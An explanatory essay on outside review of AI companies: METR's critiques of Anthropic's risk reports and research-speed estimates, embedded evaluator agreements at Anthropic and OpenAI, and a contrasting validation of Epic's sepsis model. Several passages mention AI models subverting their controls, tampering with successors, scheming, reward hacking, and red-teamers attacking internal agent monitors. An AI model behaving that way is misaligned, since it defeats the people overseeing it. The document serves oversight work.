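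Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it was not close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it was the field the company understood best. It reasoned that if the model could not automate AI research, it presumably could not automate other dangerous research either, so the risk was very low.

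Anthropic once had tests that could support the first step of its argument, but its models came to score too high on most of them for the results to rule anything out. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software.

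Of the 16, three at first said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's most damaging criticism of the survey concerned its answer options. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance of a model that can replace researchers would have given the same answer as 16 people who put the chance at 1%, even though a 40% chance would be alarming. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any number.

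METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately even with better options. Its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. It was especially doubtful when people who had spent little time with a model guessed the most it could do with better tools.

METR rated the faults in framing as minor. The survey's title and opening lines told employees that its purpose was to help rule a higher safety tier in or out. The table with the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards a lower estimate, and that the follow-up messages might too, because Anthropic sent them only to people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no particular reason to think those conversations had put strong pressure on anyone,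 but it had seen only summaries of them.

The small sample was another minor issue. If one in ten employees believed that the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five employees had never directly said that the model fell short. The company thought that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the response as a "no". METR rated this a significant issue and said that an accurate summary would have reported that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. Before finding the mistake, METR had repeated it in its March review, which said that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones.

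Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic had not shown that AI research would become automatable before other fields, such as biological weapons research. METR thought it probably would, but wanted an explicit argument. Showing that a model can't fully replace researchers also doesn't rule out danger. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

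Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplementary document containing an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the survey questions with details of the follow-up. METR could criticise the survey's wording only because it had read the questions, which the public report merely summarised.

METR again published two versions. In the updated one, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the survey and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements, so it removed its objections to both. As in March, METR recommended the original.

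### A sound conclusion and an inadequate case

Despite this criticism, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report.

These findings are compatible because one concerns how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and the other concerns whether the evidence in the report justifies believing the company's conclusion about that risk. Suppose the medical chatbot company says that its product recognises heart attacks, and offers as proof that 16 of its staff think so. If a hospital has tested the chatbot on thousands of real cases and found that it does recognise them, the company's claim is correct, but the evidence the company offered still doesn't show that.

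METR relied on evidence from outside the report to conclude that the risk was very low. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not carry out R&D in key fields. The public had also been using the model for months, with no credible report of it substantially automating any dangerous branch of science. Some of Anthropic's private evidence supported the same conclusion, but METR said it would still have needed the outside evidence. Without it, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues critical.

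Months of harmless public use can reassure people about a model already on sale, but they can't help anyone decide whether to release it. If Anthropic used the same survey for a more capable successor, it would have the same weak evidence and no record of public use to make up for it. The successor's risk might also no longer be "very low". A reader who sees only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this problem, and would probably take the agreement as approval of how the company had assessed the risk.

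It also shows that METR was doing two jobs. METR checked Anthropic's reasoning, which is close to what accountants call an attestation engagement, and drew on its own measurements, which is closer to a direct engagement. An accountant restricted to the evidence in the February report would have had to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August 2026. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also saw signs that its models were speeding up research.

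METR reviewed these two parts of the report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

The review of the section on automated R&D followed on 5 November and drew on much more evidence. METR had spent eleven weeks studying the speed of research at Anthropic, with access to a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

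That threshold measures the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the definition from the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall abilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing AI research rather than, say, more computing power.

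A model can meet this definition without being able to do anything catastrophic, because the threshold is deliberately low, to give early warning. Models that double the pace of research may be fairly safe themselves but still leave much less time to prepare for their successors. The low estimate for the July models is therefore weak evidence about the models they helped to build.

Anthropic said publicly that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was yet going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private one, which was less definite. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this more likely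 to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

In Anthropic's defence, its best estimate was below two, and the public sentence was literally true. But nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, particularly since the company's own policy treats progress as dramatically faster at two. People outside the company could learn how close the estimate was to two only because METR had read both versions.

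Cotra, who took no part in METR's project, went further and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Early that month, the company had said in a stock-market filing that it might "imminently" do so. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

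### What METR could not check

METR depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty. For several items on the 2025 checklist, Anthropic was asked to confirm that it had not left out anything important, which an outsider can't easily test. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic agreed and put out a call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it wrote the review. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown, which it needed to judge how far Opus 4 had moved beyond its predecessors.

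Some gaps came from METR's own limits. In May 2026 it did not look deeply into whether AI research would be automated before other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, or judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave its private evidence out of the public report.

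METR could not require a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish, and the terms changed over the year.

| Review | Anthropic's power over publication | What happened |
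|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Check before publication under a non-disclosure agreement; METR understood informally that it was only to prevent leaks | No changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| Automated R&D, February report, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
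| Misalignment, August report, October 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Automated R&D, August report, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

A reviewer whose client can veto publication does not meet the strict definition of independent assurance, even if the client never uses the veto. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the March and May reviews that they were under way, so Anthropic could not have suppressed one without people noticing. METR said in March that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The terms it reported in November included no veto.

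Redaction alone can still remove a great deal. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would show evaluators the evidence and have them publish reasoned conclusions. Alongside its November review, METR published a longer study of the company's research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said in the study that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can judge METR's objections to the 16-person survey for themselves, but they have to take much of its judgement about the speed-up on trust.

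## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it started from an argument the company had written and then asked for more evidence. An evaluator embedded in the company may find problems that nobody there has written about. METR had already tried this on a small scale. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. In October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee. The evaluators found new weaknesses at both companies.

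The case for longer stays is that the usual outside tests come too late. Until recently, evaluators often received a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that a tester with only the model can't see, such as whether monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had something to gain from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is sound.

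In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models, according to the pledge as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on 12 September. Both companies have since given evaluators access, but on quite different terms.

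### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of the speed of research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. It began before Amodei's pledge and was mostly over by 15 October, when Anthropic announced that METR had started to receive employee-like access.

The study was small for such a large question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff on the project amounted to about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is a little more than half a year's work for one person. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six people worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, which is a headcount rather than a measure of working time.

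METR interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff and studied benchmark results for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, employee surveys and records of how much the company used AI. When it reviewed the pilot sabotage report a year earlier, it had done one interview by the time it wrote up its findings. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR could therefore see unreleased models' scores but was not free to run whatever tests it chose on them.

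Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens for using Anthropic's models. METR used most of the tokens to analyse data. METR can afford to work without a fee because it has other funders, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

METR controlled its own conclusions. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic could not veto publication, but it could remove any non-public information from the text.

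### The estimate and its uncertainty

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

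This interval includes values above and below two, so the benchmark scores alone aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic's progress had doubled, which is the company's early-warning threshold.

The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of method. When METR analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offers two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are presumably the worse guide. METR considers "about twice" highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure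 were near 1.3 or 3.

METR is even less sure about the cause, but guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica, but thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

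The qualifier "well-specified" also matters. A programming problem with an automatic check is well specified, but deciding which line of research deserves the next six months is not. Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work. News coverage can easily omit this qualifier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, which is a broader claim than METR's.

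### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's contract let it disclose redactions and state whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so it could tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the most informative evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

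Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason here than in most reviews, because the danger under study is that AI research may speed up faster than anyone can manage. A detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. However, withholding this information also benefits Anthropic commercially, and Anthropic decided which passages contained it.

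Brinsa responds that the public got "the verdict without the evidence". This criticism is harder to dismiss because METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Another competent reviewer might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and nobody outside the two organisations can check.

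Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An outsider can't repeat an analysis without the data. One remedy would be to give the full text to a second outside reviewer under the same duty of secrecy, which would test METR's reading of Anthropic's methods and still protect them from competitors.

Readers at least know that they are relying on METR's word. If the contract had allowed undisclosed redactions, the report would have looked complete to them.

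### OpenAI's four agreements

In September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the terms included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them. Such delays are normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. They make less sense for a finding about how managers reached a decision, because there is nothing to patch.

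OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). They work on site, and the programme has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI said that, depending on the evaluation, assessors would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

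Apollo has the broadest question. It wants to know whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, which it calls subversion. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it described a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
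- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Evidence could contradict any of these claims, which makes them better criteria than most of what companies say about loss of control. They are much harder to confirm than to disprove. A single transcript could disprove the claim about internal use, but supporting it would take good records of nearly everything the models did. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on stress-testing the company's methods for preventing scheming, so it knows the subject well but is a research partner of the company it is assessing.

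METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it receives. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR set its own priorities within that run, test versions of the model from different points in training, and read the records that OpenAI's monitors produced. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another test of the monitors themselves.

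Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and to the models' raw chains of thought. They will also see selected internal tests, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier runs.

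Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This term is valuable because OpenAI faces no consequences for a refusal that stays secret.

Under a different kind of agreement, Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company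 improve its product is different from judging that product for the public. Goodfire's involvement should not count as third-party review unless Goodfire also reports its own conclusions.

### What OpenAI can hold back

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Apollo's agreement also allows redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is welcome but may be hard to enforce, since an embarrassing fact about an unreleased model is usually also confidential. Transluce and Apollo can both tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, much as METR did at Anthropic.

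Transluce also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that does not appear in METR's published terms at Anthropic. Outsiders can't otherwise test these models, and Apollo argued for embedding partly on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise with them. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked on the public model but missed deception in the internal one, it could publish only the first finding.

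Somebody other than OpenAI's management would still learn about the failure, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety work. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Like internal audit, this is a safeguard if the committee acts on what it reads. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and Brundage and colleagues wanted some full reports to reach regulators too.

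Apollo is also not allowed to publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can look for the logs and publish the information if it finds them. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

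The rule has some merit, because one employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and a careful auditor would look for corroboration anyway. But staff are most useful to an evaluator when they describe something the company has not recorded or would prefer not to confirm, and the rule makes this information the hardest to use.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise almost at once. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.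 None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Von Arx argues that employees can show evaluators what they are missing, such as documents they wouldn't have known to request. Access to Slack would help for the same reason, since staff may discuss a problem there for weeks before anyone writes a report on it. But Slack also holds a great deal of private and commercially sensitive conversation, and thieves may target outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reading messages on a company laptop in OpenAI's office would reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it.

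OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The assessors have not claimed the stronger label. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo called its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, had said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible one.

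That article, from 4 December, described a more serious disagreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. If the scope stays that narrow, Apollo could perhaps say something about whether that part of training encouraged subversion, but very little about whether models had attempted subversion across OpenAI's internal use. OpenAI's agreement lets Apollo explain such limits publicly, so the most likely downside is an inconclusive report rather than a falsely reassuring one.

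The terms OpenAI has published so far fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz reaches the same view, though he welcomes the programme and calls the four assessors good choices. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which may be true, and did not mention the September pledge. A fair comparison with Anthropic is harder, because Anthropic calls METR's access "employee-like", but that access also had limits during METR's study, and few employees of any large company can see everything. It would be more informative if both companies listed which models, records, messages and people an evaluator can reach without asking permission.

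### Accenture, and who pays

Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a large consultancy, to evaluate and red-team its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. It announced the arrangement on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

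Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work, which it admits is not ideal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In a later statement on evaluators, Anthropic listed independence among the things they need and said they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Like equity, a long, valuable contract can give an evaluator an interest in the client's success.

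Payment is unsettled, and Anthropic wrote that there are "as yet, no standards" for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings. The two companies have therefore negotiated each arrangement separately, and the results are hard to compare.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Main terms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Speed of AI research | Eleven weeks; about 2.5 full-time staff; no payment, but free tokens; no company veto | Anthropic may redact any non-public information, and METR may disclose that it did |
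| Accenture at Anthropic | Model abilities, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays; Faculty leads the work | No agreed standard for access or reporting |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their controls | Four months; six staff; two public reports | Redactions; approved contacts; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Some findings published | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
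| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment, but free computing; unredacted findings go to a board committee | Redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but Gyges argues that it would not make METR a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside. He also considers it too small for the job.

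Gyges wrote this in September. Two months later, METR published an account of Anthropic's research speed that was less reassuring than the one the company gave the public in August. This is some evidence that these ties do not stop METR from contradicting Anthropic. The complaint about size is still reasonable, since the equivalent of two and a half people spent eleven weeks on one question about one company.

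His objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, so a bank that dislikes their questions can't make them leave. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and has no power to stay if Anthropic withdraws that invitation.

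## External validation of a hospital sepsis model

A hospital can check software it already runs by comparing the software's predictions with what happened to its own patients. Unlike METR at Anthropic, it doesn't need an invitation. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published such a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs.

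The hospital used the software, so it was strictly a second party. The study still counts as external validation because the developer had not used data from Michigan's patients to build the model.

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, developed the Epic Sepsis Model and released it in 2018. The model uses information from a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, to calculate a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chose. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model when the study came out. The Michigan researchers described their study as the first independent validation of the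 model.

### Ranking patients by risk

The researchers reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

The Michigan researchers measured the model's discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who will develop a condition from those who won't. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Here, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. The Michigan researchers found 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64.

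The University of Michigan's public summary, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, describes the model as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time. This is correct in the sense that, when one patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time. It doesn't mean that 63% of the model's alerts were correct.

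The researchers also found that the model was poorly calibrated, meaning its predicted risks didn't match how often patients developed sepsis. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them will develop it. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged, but doctors who relied on the predictions would badly underestimate their patients' risk.

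### One right alert in eight

Staff respond to alerts, so the results at the alert threshold matter more to them than the AUC. At the Michigan hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity).

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and 7% of them develop sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the results would look like this:

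| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 23 out of 181 in this example, or about one in eight. The study reported 12%. With a specificity of 83%, the model raises alerts for 17% of patients without sepsis, and these patients account for most of the alerts because they outnumber patients with sepsis by 13 to one. An alert raises a patient's chance of having sepsis from 7% to about 13%, and the absence of one lowers it only to about 6%.

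The positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. At a hospital where only 3% of patients develop it, about one alert in 18 would be correct, given the same sensitivity and specificity.

Even a correct alert is of little use if doctors are already treating the patient. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Those 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis, so the model caught more than 7% of the cases that clinicians missed. Fierce Healthcare quoted the researchers as writing that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", which is easy to misread as 7% of the missed cases.

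### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which might suit a rapid response team, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also said hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that in real use it would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

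The objection about the threshold is weak. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) explains that the hospital's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The model already missed 67% of patients with sepsis at that threshold, and a higher one would have missed more. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUC, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds.

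Epic had a better point about the 183 patients, since earlier treatment might have saved some of them. But the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find one of the 183.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see its formula, inputs and accuracy figures. That access is useful to a hospital with its own statisticians, but patients and researchers elsewhere don't have it. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, credited Epic with helping hospitals run other developers' models. But according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), he argued that a company that both controls the platform and builds models for it should face more scrutiny. He also called for more regulation of clinical software, some of which European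 Union law treats as a medical device.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise guide to who had sepsis.

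The gap between the AUC of 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore reflects a different definition of sepsis as well as a different hospital. A later study that defined sepsis by diagnostic codes found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model, which suggests that the definition mattered a lot.

### Why models do worse at a new hospital

Some loss of performance is normal. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for researchers, warns that a model often looks excellent on the data used to build it but does much worse on separate data, even from the same population. The model also learned chance patterns in the original records.

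A new hospital also has different patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside tests of the first version of Epic's model and found an average AUC of 0.65. That average warrants some caution because two of its three studies came from the University of Michigan and covered overlapping periods. The third study covered nine hospitals in one network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

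The model did worse in the hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One likely reason is that very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood results even without sepsis, which makes sepsis harder to detect.

Medical practice also varies between hospitals and changes over time. Hospitals bill differently, so a billing code for sepsis doesn't mean quite the same thing everywhere. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier, perhaps to meet a national quality measure, an antibiotic order no longer indicates the same degree of illness.

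The first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, in which case a score that rises afterwards gives the doctor no new information. Researchers call this problem label leakage. It can make a model look much better than it is, and it makes the model depend on the habits of the clinicians whose records it was trained on.

Kamran and colleagues tested for label leakage in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. When they used every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. When they used only scores from before patients met the definition of sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they also excluded scores recorded after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Some of the last drop may have another cause, because the records contained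 far fewer orders at that stage. Still, hospitals want the model for early warning, and it gave almost no warning to clinicians who did not yet suspect sepsis.

### Setting the criteria in advance

Epic and the Michigan researchers argued about definitions and thresholds after the results were known. Researchers can avoid much of this kind of dispute by specifying the outcome, threshold, sample size and comparison before they start.

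The choice of sepsis definition can change the result considerably, so a developer who chooses it after testing could report only the most favorable figure. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 patient visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. They evaluated the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for American hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the consensus definition used to train the model, and 0.85 under a public health surveillance definition.

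Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can similarly make a model look better than it is. Researchers can instead use the hospital's existing threshold, or decide in advance that the model must catch, say, 60% of cases and then count the false alarms.

The sample also has to include enough people who develop sepsis. A study with 50 sepsis cases that found an AUC of 0.70 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.78, too wide to distinguish a poor model from a fairly good one. The choice of comparison matters too, because a model that beats chance may still do no better than an older model or the nurses on the ward.

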